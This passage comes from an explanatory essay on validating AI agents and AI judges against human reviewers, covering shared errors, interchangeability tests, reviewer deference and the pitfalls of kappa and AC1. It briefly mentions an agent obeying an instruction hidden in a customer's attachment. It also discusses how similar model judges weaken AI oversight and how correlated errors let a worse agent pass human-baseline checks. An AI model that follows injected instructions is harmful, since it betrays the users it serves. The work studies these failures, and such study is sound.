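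The panel's three members agreed on the exact grade only slightly more often than chance would produce, and on average they graded the disease as more severe than the repository did. Baltay and colleagues do not claim that the panel was right. The students' error rate is therefore 40% by one expert reference and 22% by another that leaves out the hard cases. An evaluator who uses a human error rate in a correction needs to know which reference produced it and which cases were included.

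### Cases with more than one acceptable answer

So far we have assumed that when two people disagree, at least one of them is wrong. That assumption fails when the standard allows several answers, as with small goodwill refunds. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this *rating indeterminacy*. Evaluations usually hide it by requiring each judge to pick one answer, which the paper calls forced choice.

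An earlier version of the work, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), separates three reasons why people give different answers. They may interpret the task differently, they may make a slip, or they may find several answers acceptable and have to choose one. In matrix notation:

- O = F E θ

Here θ is the distribution of the sets of answers people would endorse after careful thought, E describes their slips, F describes how they choose when a set contains several answers, and O is the distribution of answers the evaluator sees.

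Different opinions can produce the same O. Suppose 60% of reviewers refuse a request and 40% approve it. The 60% may believe only refusal is right and the 40% only approval, or all the reviewers may consider both answers acceptable and 60% happen to choose refusal. An agent that approves the request contradicts the opinion of most reviewers in the first case and of none in the second.

When an agent must approve or refuse every request, even those where either answer is acceptable, one faultless agent can look much worse than another. Suppose that either answer is acceptable for 20% of requests, that each person independently approves 80% of those, and that nobody makes a mistake on the rest. Two people then disagree on 6.4% of all requests. An agent that always approves when either answer is acceptable disagrees with each person on 4%, while one that always refuses disagrees on 16%. Neither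 agent has made an error, but an evaluator who counts disagreements would reject the second because it disagrees with people more often than they disagree with each other.

In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models, Guerdan and colleagues found that validating AI judges against forced-choice ratings could lead to selecting one that performed up to 31% worse than the one selected by their own method. Their method asks raters for a "response set", meaning every answer they consider reasonable. To compare an agent with a human judge, an evaluator could ask the judge to mark every decision the policy allows before choosing one, and then count only agent decisions outside that set as errors. But a hurried judge may mark both answers as acceptable whenever a case is difficult, and the evaluator would then miss real agent errors.

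### Human disagreement as the standard

If nobody can say which answers are right, an evaluator can count an agent as good enough when it disagrees with people no more than they disagree with each other. This standard is popular because it needs no answer key. Utah's prescription pilot, discussed in a later section, uses a baseline of this kind.

Medical imaging researchers call this idea interchangeability, and the biostatistician Nancy Obuchowski developed statistical tests for it. The evaluator measures how often two readers agree when both use the current imaging test, then how often a reader using the new test agrees with a reader using the current one. If the second rate is about as high as the first, switching tests adds no more variation than switching readers already does. Barnhart and Haber describe a related idea, individual equivalence, in which two methods are interchangeable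 only if their measurements differ about as little as repeated measurements by one method.

*Testing for Interchangeability of Imaging Tests* distinguishes interchangeability from replacement. A new test that replaces an old one should be at least as accurate, and checking this requires a reference standard. Two tests are interchangeable if doctors could switch between them without affecting individual patients' diagnoses, which can be checked without a reference standard. A new scan that finds tumours the old one misses does affect diagnoses, so it may not be interchangeable with the old one because it is better. An agent can likewise fail to be interchangeable with human judges because it is more accurate than they are.

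### Which agents pass

Suppose that there are two options and one right answer per case, and that the two people have the same error rate. By the identity in the previous section, the agent's disagreement with either person is agent error + human error − 2 × the error they share. The two people's disagreement is 2 × human error − 2 × the error that they share with each other. If the first figure must not exceed the second, the agent passes when:

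- agent error − human error ≤ 2 × (agent–human shared error − human–human shared error)

The standard therefore compares error rates correctly only if the agent shares mistakes with each person as often as the two people share them with each other. An agent that shares mistakes more often can pass even if it is less accurate than the people, and one that shares them less often can fail even if it is more accurate.

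Suppose two people are each wrong in 10% of cases, independently of each other. They are both wrong in 1% of cases and disagree on 18%, so an agent passes if it disagrees with each of them on at most 18%. If the agent's errors are independent of theirs, it passes only if its error rate is 10% or less, which is what the evaluator would want. With an error rate of 20%, it would disagree with each person on 26% of cases and fail. But if an agent with that error rate repeats 60% of each person's mistakes, it disagrees with each person on only 18% of cases and passes, although it is wrong twice as often as they are. An agent that repeats all of their mistakes and adds many of its own could be wrong in 28% of cases and still pass.

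Now suppose that the two people still err in 10% of cases each, but make the same mistake in 8%. This could easily happen if both learned the job from the same handbook, which had an outdated refund limit. They disagree with each other on only 4% of cases. A perfect agent disagrees with each of them on 10%, always because the person is wrong, so it fails. An agent that makes only the shared mistakes disagrees with each of them on 2% and passes.

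| Disagreement between the two people | Agent error | Error the agent shares with each person | Agent's disagreement with each person | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 0% | 0% | 10% | Passes |
| 18% | 10% | 1% | 18% | Passes |
| 18% | 20% | 2% | 26% | Fails |
| 18% | 20% | 6% | 18% | Passes |
| 4% | 0% | 0% | 10% | Fails |
| 4% | 8% | 8% | 2% | Passes |

When the two people disagree on only 4% of cases, an agent must be wrong in at least 6% to pass, by the range in the previous section. This excludes every agent that is much better than the people, although an evaluator might take the low human–human disagreement as a sign of a demanding standard.

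An evaluator who has only the disagreement rates can't see any of this. The 4% could come from two people who each err independently in about 2% of cases. A perfect agent would then disagree with each of them in about 2% of cases and pass.

### Tests for replacing human annotators

Language-model researchers have developed formal statistical tests that compare models with human annotators. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose one that needs at least three human annotators and 50 to 100 cases. If the annotators are Ann, Ben and Carla, the test first sets Ann aside and checks, case by case, whether the model or Ann agrees more with Ben and Carla. The model beats Ann if the share of cases in which it does at least as well as Ann is high enough compared with the share in which she does at least as well as the model. The test then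 repeats this for Ben and Carla, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

"High enough" includes an allowance for the model's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. With an allowance of 0.2 and a large enough sample, a model can count as beating an expert even if the expert agrees better with the others in 25% of cases and the model agrees better in only 10%. A larger allowance for experts makes sense when the aim is to save money on labelling data, since experts cost more. For an agent that renews prescriptions, it seems backwards, because people tend to use experts where mistakes matter most.

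The paper also proves that when the task is to choose between categories, the optimal judge always gives the majority answer of the human annotators. If two of three claims handlers wrongly approve a claim, the optimal judge approves it too, and a judge that correctly refuses it scores lower. The theorem assumes that the annotators' collective answer is the best available substitute for the truth. That is reasonable for judging the tone of a restaurant review, but less so when the annotators have all misread the same policy.

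*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) is a newer version that doesn't require the same people to label every case. It draws three human answers for each case, replaces one with the model's, and compares agreement within the mixed panels with agreement within the human ones. It measures agreement with a chance-corrected statistic, a type that a later section explains. By default, a model passes if the test can rule out an increase in disagreement of more than 10%. With a standard prompt, 18 models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. The result depended mostly on the task. Every model tested passed at identifying sentiment in restaurant reviews, and none passed on a dataset about persuasion.

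There is some evidence that passing goes together with accuracy. One of the datasets, which contains photographs of objects, has a separate set of correct labels that individual people match 94% of the time. The researchers tried 45 combinations of model and prompt on it. Nine were at least as accurate as the people, and eight of those passed. None of the other 36 did. This is encouraging, but people's mistakes with such photographs are probably more scattered than those of colleagues who follow the same flawed instructions.

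In 49 of the 71 passes, replacing a person with the model raised agreement. Omar and colleagues take this as a sign that the model is a better choice than another person from the same pool. It may well be, if the judgments those people share are mostly right. But agreement also rises when the model repeats their shared mistakes more reliably than a distracted person would. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that the test cannot detect errors the model shares with the annotators.

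In the paper's simulations, even when people and model had the same bias, the test passed a model noisier than the people less than 5% of the time. The inequality above suggests that this is because a bias common to everyone raises both the error that the agent shares with people and the error that people share with each other, so the two increases largely cancel and the error rates can still be compared. However, the test doesn't reveal the absolute error rate, and it puts an agent without the bias at a disadvantage.

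Pooling all the human judges can also hide which of them the agent agrees with. On conversations that people had rated for safety, four models passed when compared with the whole pool. When the researchers required them to pass within each of 13 demographic groups, only one did, and the other three failed among Latinx raters. For a company, the groups might be branches or levels of seniority. If most of the sample comes from junior staff, an agent that decides as they do can pass even if the senior staff would overrule it.

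A human baseline also becomes easier to meet when the human judges get worse. If two handlers' independent error rates rise from 10% to 15% because they have less time for each claim, they disagree on 25.5% of claims instead of 18%, and an agent with independent errors can pass while being wrong on 15% of claims. Calderon and colleagues warn that someone could choose weak annotators on purpose to make a model look good, and they ask researchers to publish the annotators' expertise and agreement. An organisation could do the same by accident if it takes its baseline from the overworked reviewers the agent is supposed to relieve.

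## Do agents and people make the same mistakes?

A disagreement rate understates an agent's error rate when the agent repeats more than half of the human's mistakes. How many it repeats depends on how often each of them is wrong and on how strongly their errors are correlated. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for two language models that accept the same false claims. It works equally well for an agent and a person, with ρ for the correlation between their errors:

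- shared error = agent error × human error + ρ × √(agent error × (1 − agent error) × human error × (1 − human error))

If an agent is wrong in 8% of cases and a human in 10%, a correlation of 0.2 between their errors means that the agent repeats 24% of the human's mistakes. They then disagree on 13% of cases, well above the agent's error rate. For the agent to repeat half of the human's mistakes, the correlation would have to reach 0.52. A lower correlation is enough on a task that both do badly. If each is wrong in a third of cases, the agent repeats half of the human's mistakes at a correlation of 0.25.

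### What an agent learns from people

An agent that learns from past human decisions also learns the mistakes that people make consistently. If claims handlers have applied an outdated refund limit for years, the agent will probably apply it too, and these shared errors lower the disagreement rate. The agent doesn't learn one-off slips, because they follow no pattern. When a handler misreads a date, the agent usually gets the case right, and the disagreement rate rises even though the agent made no error.

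Language models also learn from human writing in general. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that people and models often failed on the same everyday reasoning problems, in some cases after a one-word change. People's accuracy was moderately consistent when they saw the problems again (a correlation of 0.60), so inattention doesn't fully explain their errors.

### Incomplete records

A claim file may not show that the customer has already received the money. An agent and a handler who rely on that file will probably both approve the claim, which again lowers the disagreement rate. A third person with the same file would approve it too, so a check for such errors needs information that neither the agent nor the handler had. But if the handler knows about the earlier payment from a phone call, only the agent is wrong, and the disagreement correctly counts as an agent error.

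Few studies have checked the cases on which a model and a person agreed. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) reviewed 46 records on which its best models contradicted the human annotators, and found that many of the apparent model errors were the annotators' mistakes. It did not raise the models' accuracy scores to reflect this, because the annotators might also have been wrong where the models agreed with them.

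Ranjit, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Intervention Opportunities for Suicide Prevention with Language Model Assistants*, checked cases where a language model and people agreed as well as cases where they disagreed. They used a US register in which trained staff record the circumstances of each suicide as yes-or-no variables. The model filled in the same variables from written summaries of the official records. For six variables with low agreement, an expert in suicide prevention then judged 150 disagreements and 150 agreements without seeing either answer. The expert contradicted the staff's answer in 38% of the disagreements and 13% of the agreements. If the expert was right, the model and the staff made the same mistake in that 13% of agreements.

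For variables of this kind, the model and the staff disagreed on about a third of cases. At that rate, the model would have repeated about 40% of the staff's mistakes and been wrong in about 30% of cases, slightly less often than it disagreed. Across all 50 variables, the disagreement rate averaged only 15%. If 13% of agreements were shared errors there too, the model would have repeated about two thirds of the staff's mistakes and been wrong in about 20% of cases. The share is probably lower for the easier variables. The expert also judged from the summaries alone, so some staff answers that looked wrong may have been right according to the full records.

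### Hard cases and misleading ones

Difficulty also makes errors coincide, but only up to a point. If a case is so unclear that the agent and the human can only guess between two answers, as with a blurred photograph of a damaged car, the agent repeats half of the human's mistakes by chance. When it repeats half, the disagreement rate equals the agent's error rate. The disagreement rate is lower than the error rate only if the agent repeats more than half of the human's mistakes. For that to happen, some cases have to mislead the agent rather than leave it guessing, as a well-forged invoice can fool both the agent and the human.

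In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), Li, Yu and Li gave 32 language models from ten companies three language tasks with 1,000 items each. In the first two tasks, the models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, they chose the better of two explanations for an event. The reference answer for each item was the most common answer among 100 people. All 32 models disagreed with the reference on 38 items in the first task, 8 in the second and 4 in the third. If the models' errors were independent, far fewer than one such item per task would be expected.

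The models may share a mistake on these items, the items may be hard, or the human answer may be wrong. Difficulty alone is unlikely to be the explanation, since 32 models guessing at random among three answers would all miss the human answer only about once in 430,000 items. Nearly every model must have leaned away from the human answer, perhaps because the item misled them or because that answer was poor. The researchers drew a third of the items from those on which people disagreed most, so some of the human answers probably won by only a few votes.

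These 50 items would all show up as disagreements between the models and the human majority, and only a comparison of the models with one another could miss them. Items on which all the models agreed with a wrong majority are a bigger problem for a human comparison. Li and colleagues' method can't find those items because it treats the majority as correct.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) gives some evidence that models share a bias. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items in a similar task. About half of these mistakes came from answering "contradiction" too readily, although that was the right answer for only 16.5% of the items.

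### When one model checks another

Many evaluators replace the human judge with a language model, and human reviewers may consult one before they decide. Errors that models share with each other then also affect the comparison.

Models from the same family can give nearly the same answers. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked four OpenAI models to mark the first mistake in 57 runs by coding agents. Two GPT-6 models marked the same step in 52 runs. The next most similar pair, GPT-5.5 and o3, did so in 21, so agreement depended more on the models' generation than on the company that made them. A human annotator and a Claude model agreed on 15 of 30 failed runs, more often than either agreed with any of the four OpenAI models.

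Shen and colleagues tested whether the marked steps mattered by restarting the agents many times from just before and just after each one. Each GPT-6 model marked 46 steps in failed runs, and at 30 of them the agent's chance of success did not fall. The two models agreed almost perfectly, but by this standard most of their shared answers were wrong.

Choosing a judge from another model family only partly avoids shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. Models from the same company were more alike, but accurate models tended to make the same mistakes even when they came from different companies. In Li and colleagues' data, drawing nine judges from nine different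 families instead of at random raised their measure of diversity by at most 2.4%.

Gorbett and colleagues read models' judgments from their internal activity. With one method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly. Shared error also depends on how accurate each judge is, so a more independent judge that is wrong more often may be no improvement.

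Correlations vary widely between studies. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average of 0.21 for ten model judges, while Li and colleagues' figures imply averages between 0.43 and 0.49. On Li and colleagues' two-option task, the average model contradicted the human majority on 9.4% of items. Two such models would share about 53% of their mistakes and disagree on roughly 9% of items. Their disagreement rate would be close to their error rate, but only because the share of mistakes they have in common happens to be near one half. Shared errors on this scale also make statistical models that estimate error rates without a trusted judge less reliable.

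Comparing models with each other can also hide something that people know and models don't. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two kinds of AI judge agreed with each other more than with human raters when they graded work against written criteria. The data cannot separate the possible causes. The raters may have followed conventions that the criteria left out. The models may have read the criteria too literally, learned the same habits in training or avoided giving top grades. Some of the gap may also come from disagreement among the raters.

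An evaluator can detect some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues ask two models separately about a claim and its opposite, such as whether one number is smaller than another and whether it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and this check alone could prove that at least 11% were. The check misses every pair in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. An evaluator could adapt it to an agent and a person by planting pairs of requests in which exactly one request should be refused.

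### A measure of similar mistakes

Two accurate judges agree often even if their errors are unrelated, so raw agreement is a poor measure of whether they make the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from *error consistency*, a statistic that other researchers devised to compare the mistakes of image classifiers with those of people. It counts how often two judges are both right or both wrong, and then corrects for chance:

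- similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two independent judges who are each right 90% of the time are both right in 81% of cases and both wrong in 1%, so chance agreement is 82%. If two judges with that accuracy actually match in 91% of cases, they exceed chance by 9 points out of a possible 18, so their similarity is 0.5. A score of zero means that they match as often as independent judges with the same accuracy would, and a negative score means that they match less often.

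Goel and colleagues make two changes and call the result *Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement* (CAPA). Different wrong answers count as disagreement. The measure also uses the probability that each model gives to every option, because a model that favours an answer by 51% to 49% differs from one that is 99% sure. For each question, observed agreement is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. Chance agreement becomes:

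- p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) / (number of options − 1)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the right answer. With two options and no probabilities, CAPA is the same as error consistency. For the agent and human with error rates of 8% and 10%, a score of about 0.51 means that the agent repeats half of the human's mistakes. The evaluator needs the right answers to calculate chance agreement, so CAPA can measure shared error only in a checked sample.

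In one study, nine models judged the answers of 39 others to questions with known solutions. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after a correction for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% versus 41%). Among 130 models, the mistakes of more capable models were also more alike, even when the models came from different developers. The study doesn't establish that similarity causes the higher scores, and its models are now old, but the correlations in Li and colleagues' 2026 data suggest that the problem remains.

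### Reviewers who see the agent's answer

So far the human has decided without seeing the agent's answer. A reviewer who sees it may adopt it in place of their own, which removes a disagreement. Suppose the agent is wrong in 8% of cases, the human is wrong in 10%, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 16.4% of cases if the human doesn't see the agent's answer. If the human sees it and adopts it in half of those cases, the disagreement rate falls to 8.2%. If the human adopts it in three quarters of them, the rate falls to 4.1%, although the agent is still wrong in 8% of cases.

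How much people defer to AI depends on the setting. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, paid 1,501 people to judge whether statements were true. Participants saw an AI's estimate of the probability that each statement was true, and they could search the web. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI gave even odds.

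Yet the participants did not simply copy the AI. When its estimate was below 33% or above 69%, they would have been more accurate if they had always followed it, so disagreements on those statements were more often the person's mistake than the AI's. The researchers attribute this mainly to participants' overconfidence in what they had found out themselves, and estimate that the reduced effort did little harm to the quality of that information. But participants earned a bonus for each correct answer, and a reviewer with a daily quota may check less carefully.

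Reviewers' individual judgments can change even when their overall disagreement rate stays the same. In *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement*, Olayinka (2026) analysed five readers who marked cell nuclei in breast cancer images, first without and later with suggestions from an algorithm, and compared both sets of labels with the output of a different AI system. In 19.6% of 5,188 pairs of reader and nucleus, the reader switched between agreeing and disagreeing with that system. The changes cancelled out almost exactly, so average agreement was 54.7% both times.

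The suggestions may not have caused all of these changes, because the order was not random and readers may change their minds on a second look anyway. If the suggestions had come from the system under evaluation, the changes would probably have favoured that system.

Seeing the same answer also makes reviewers agree with each other more. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, a measure of agreement between radiologists rose from 0.52 to 0.74 when the AI helped them. The AI may have corrected their mistakes, led them to make the same new ones, or both. Two reviewers who have seen the agent's draft therefore provide weaker evidence than two who have not, even if they agree more.

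### Where agents and people fail differently

There is also good evidence that AI systems and people make some different errors. In the fact-checking experiment, the AI's estimates correlated only weakly with the judgments of people without AI help (0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones). These are correlations between probabilities, so they don't translate directly into a share of repeated mistakes. One likely reason they are low is that the people could search the web and the AI could not. An agent and a handler who read the same file have less opportunity to differ.

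Medical images give similar results, even when the AI and the radiologists see the same picture. *Comparing Radiologists' and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms* used 30 mammograms. The AI did poorly on seven and most radiologists were wrong on six, but only one was in both groups. If all of these count as errors, the AI disagreed with most radiologists on 11 mammograms, or 37%, while it was wrong on 23%. An overlap of one is about what independent errors would produce, but 30 images are too few for a reliable estimate.

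AI systems and people can also make different kinds of mistakes. van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, examined 26 cancers on which an AI system and human readers had disagreed. The cancers the AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those people missed. On review, radiologists rated more of the human misses than the AI misses as very visible, which suggests lapses of attention that an AI system has no particular reason to repeat. Because the sample contains only disagreements, it can't be used to estimate how many cancers both missed.

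An agent can also make mistakes that no competent person would, such as obeying an instruction hidden in a customer's attachment. A blind human judge will usually expose such a mistake by disagreeing with the agent. If all of the agent's mistakes are of this kind, the disagreement rate overstates the agent's error rate by the human's full error rate.

Disagreement always overstates the agent's error once the agent errs less than half as often as the human, because the agent then makes too few mistakes to repeat half of the human's. Kim and colleagues observed the same effect when models judged other models. The judges scored models more accurate than themselves too low and less accurate ones too high. As agents improve, more of them will probably err less than half as often as the humans they are compared with. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that human help would add almost nothing on their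 task if they replaced their 2024 model with one from 2026.

Even then, the disagreements may not show where the agent goes wrong. Suppose the human is wrong on 100 of 1,000 cases, and the agent makes the same mistake on 20 of those 100 and no others. They disagree on the remaining 80, so the disagreement rate is four times the agent's error rate. The agent is right on all 80, so reviewing every disagreement would find none of its 20 mistakes.

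## Why can agreement be high while kappa is low?

When one answer is much more common than the other, two judges can agree on most cases without ever recognising the same problem. If a human refuses 2% of requests, an agent that approves everything agrees with the human 98% of the time. Many evaluators therefore report *Cohen's kappa*, a statistic from 1960 that corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

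- kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Error consistency, from the previous section, has the same form but requires an answer key. Kappa needs only how often each judge gives each answer. If the agent refuses a share p of the requests and the human a share q, then:

- chance agreement = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

The agent that approves everything has a rejection rate p of 0, and the human judge has a rejection rate q of 0.02, so chance agreement is 98%. Observed agreement is also 98%. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, so it is 0 here, on a scale where complete agreement gives 1.

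### Two paradoxes

Suppose that an agent and a human agree on 900 of 1,000 requests, and that each of them refuses half of the requests. Chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is 0.80. If they still agree on 900 requests but each approves 95% of them, chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, and kappa is −0.05. Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described this in 1990 as a paradox of high agreement and low kappa. The formula for kappa gives the size of the gap:

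- agreement − kappa = disagreement rate × chance agreement / (1 − chance agreement)

The gap between raw agreement and kappa equals the disagreement rate when chance agreement is 50%, but it is about 9.5 times the disagreement rate when chance agreement is 90.5%. In the second case, kappa falls to zero when the disagreement rate is only 9.5%.

Kappa is low in this example because the agent and the human each refused 50 requests but never the same one, so all 900 agreements are approvals. Two unrelated judges with these refusal rates would share only two or three refusals on average. Sharing none could easily be chance, and a kappa that depends on so few cases is imprecise.

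Feinstein and Cicchetti's other paradox is that kappa can rise when the two judges' answer rates differ. Suppose that an agent and a human both refuse 200 of 1,000 requests, both approve 500, and disagree on 300. If each refuses 150 of those 300, kappa is 0.34. If the human refuses all 300, kappa is 0.40. The agent now approves 60% of the requests the human refuses, but kappa is higher because judges with different refusal rates would agree less often by chance. More one-sided disagreement always raises kappa when the numbers of shared refusals and shared approvals stay the same.

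### Three proposed repairs

*Prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa* (PABAK) fixes chance agreement at 50%, however often the judges give each answer. With two options, it equals 2 × agreement − 1, so it adds no information beyond raw agreement.

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed *AC1* in 2008. It has the same form as kappa but a different chance term, in which r is the average of the two judges' refusal rates:

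- chance agreement for AC1 = 2 × r × (1 − r)

Like kappa's, this chance term is 50% when the answers split evenly. As one answer comes to dominate, it falls towards zero, while kappa's rises towards 100%. The rationale is that judges agree by chance only when they guess, and two judges who give one answer nearly every time are probably not guessing. But an agent that approves everything isn't guessing either, and it still can't tell a good request from a bad one.

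Cicchetti and Feinstein's own solution, in a companion paper, was to report agreement on each answer separately. For refusals:

- agreement on refusals = 2 × both refuse / (agent's refusals + human's refusals)

This is roughly the chance that one judge refuses a request, given that the other does. The table applies all the measures to the examples above and adds an agent that shares half of the human's refusals.

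| Refusals in 1,000 requests | Agreement | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 | Agreement on approvals | Agreement on refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 each, 450 shared | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 90% | 90% |
| 50 each, none shared | 90% | −0.05 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 95% | 0% |
| 20 each, 10 shared | 98% | 0.49 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 99% | 50% |
| Human 20, agent none | 98% | 0 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 99% | 0% |

PABAK and AC1 give the agent in the last row, which approves everything, the same score as the agent that finds half of the human's refusals. To four decimals, AC1 is slightly higher for the agent that approves everything (0.9796 compared with 0.9792). Only kappa and the separate agreement on refusals show that one agent finds refusals and the other finds none.

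With two options, AC1 always lies between PABAK and raw agreement. If two judges agree on 98% of cases, AC1 is between 0.96 and 0.98, even if they never agree on a refusal. *AnyGroundBench* (2026), a benchmark for video models, reports 91% agreement and an AC1 of 0.879 between people who checked its data, and concludes that their decisions were "highly reliable". But AC1 is at least 0.82 whenever agreement is 91%, so the high value is weak evidence that the checkers recognised the same bad items.

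Researchers disagree about whether to use kappa when one answer is much more common than the other. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, leave it out because it falls sharply in that situation. In one of their sets of 100 pairs, AC1 is 0.958, although both annotators gave the rare answer on only one pair and the counts imply a kappa of about 0.3. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) uses kappa because it "handles class imbalance in a robust manner". Kappa does at least give no credit for ignoring the rare class, and that class matters most when an agent has to refuse dangerous requests.

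### Doctors and scientists who agree on what is good

For *BanTMedQA* (Ahmed, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026), a set of medical questions from patients in Bangladesh, two doctors independently checked each of 2,000 answers that another doctor had written. Both approved 1,804 answers, both rejected four, and they disagreed on the other 192. Agreement was 90.4%, AC1 was 0.894 and kappa was −0.011.

Ahmed and colleagues call kappa uninformative here because approvals dominate, but one doctor's rejection also did not make the other's more likely. The second doctor rejected 4% of the answers that the first had rejected and 5% of those that the first had approved. Most rejections were probably false alarms or differences in standards. The researchers concede that they can't claim agreement beyond chance. They kept only answers that both doctors approved, a strict rule that may still have removed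 few bad answers.

In a larger study, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. For 27 of the papers, a second scientist rated the same criticisms. The table shows how well the two scientists agreed on whether a criticism was correct.

| Who wrote the criticism | Number rated twice | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
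|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 568 | 84.7% | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| AI reviewers | 340 | 87.6% | 0.47 | 0.84 |

The study uses AC1 as its main coefficient and, following a common scale, describes agreement on correctness as almost perfect. But its figures for human-written criticisms imply that the two scientists agreed that 470 were correct and 11 were incorrect, and disagreed on 87. When one scientist considered a human-written criticism incorrect, the other agreed only about 20% of the time, compared with a little over half the time for AI-written criticisms. This difference shows up in kappa but barely in AC1.

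The low agreement matters less for comparing reviewers than for judging individual criticisms. Experts rated 92% of the criticisms from each paper's best human reviewer as correct, against 82% to 86% for the three AI reviewers. Random rating errors would tend to shrink such a gap, not create it. But one expert's opinion is not reliable enough to identify which particular human criticisms were wrong.

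### Better agreement without a better kappa

The same problem arises when people judge whether an agent followed the rules. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), Im ran AI agents on tau2-bench, a benchmark in which they handle requests from simulated airline and retail customers and can change a database. Im and a colleague then labelled 120 of the 2,160 conversations, partly for whether the agent had followed company policy.

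The two annotators agreed on only 65.0% of the policy labels. They then met and decided to judge compliance by the state at the end of the conversation, ignoring missteps that the agent had corrected, and independently relabelled all 120. Agreement rose to 74.2% and AC1 rose from 0.315 to 0.595, but kappa fell from 0.317 to 0.306. Im explains that both annotators now answered "compliant" more often, which raised the agreement expected by chance.

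The published statistics also show that one annotator was the more lenient in 34 of the 42 first-round disagreements. Chance agreement was about 49%, and it can fall below 50% only if one annotator answered "compliant" more than half the time and the other less than half. This imbalance made the first kappa slightly higher than it would have been if the disagreements had been evenly split, which is an example of the second paradox.

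In the second round, both annotators found a violation in 13 conversations, and only one did in 31. Agreement on violations was therefore 46%, down from at least 59% in the first round, even though AC1 nearly doubled. The new rule made violations rarer and changed what counted as one, so the decline doesn't prove that the annotators judged less carefully. But an evaluator who looked only at overall agreement or AC1 would have missed it.

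After the annotators settled their disagreements, Im compared four automatic evaluators with the final labels. None matched the policy labels better than a rule that always answers "compliant". That rule was right in an estimated 68.8% of conversations but has a kappa of 0.

### An audit of 21 AI judges

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) compared the judgments of 21 language models with human judgments on three benchmarks. On MT-Bench, where judges choose the better of two chatbot answers or declare a tie, the models agreed with people 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. The gaps between agreement and kappa ranged from 33.8 to 41.3 percentage points. Norman and colleagues conclude that raw agreement greatly overstates how well AI judges can tell good answers from bad ones.

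Chance agreement alone can't explain gaps this large. If the three verdicts were equally common, chance agreement would be about a third, as the paper assumes, and 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78, a gap of under eight points. Most of the rest probably comes from ties, because the agreement figures leave out comparisons that people called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. On RewardBench, which has two options and no ties, the gaps are 6 to 21 points, somewhat above each judge's disagreement rate. That is roughly what the kappa formula gives when chance agreement is near 50%.

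RewardBench also shows that a kappa of 0 doesn't always mean a useless judge. Its standard set-up puts the better answer first every time, so the correct label never varies. Chance agreement then equals observed agreement, so kappa is 0 for every judge. When the researchers randomised the order, the same models had kappas between 0.62 and 0.90. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of social media posts about AI harms, likewise reports a kappa of exactly 0 for samples in which one annotator always gave the same answer. You can't tell from such a sample whether the other annotator recognises the rare class. Finding out requires more cases of that class, not a different coefficient.

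### Why no coefficient measures correctness

All of these coefficients use only the four counts, which don't include the right answers. The table shows the consequence for the example with rare refusals from the section on disagreement rates, where 2% of requests need a refusal and the human is wrong in 3.3% of cases. It compares that human with the original agent and three other agents.

| Agent | Agent error | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Agreement on refusals |
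|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 0% | 96.7% | 0.47 | 0.96 | 49% |
| Original agent | 1.1% | 95.7% | 0.40 | 0.95 | 42% |
| Approves everything | 2.0% | 95.5% | 0 | 0.95 | 0% |
| Copies every human decision | 3.3% | 100% | 1 | 1 | 100% |

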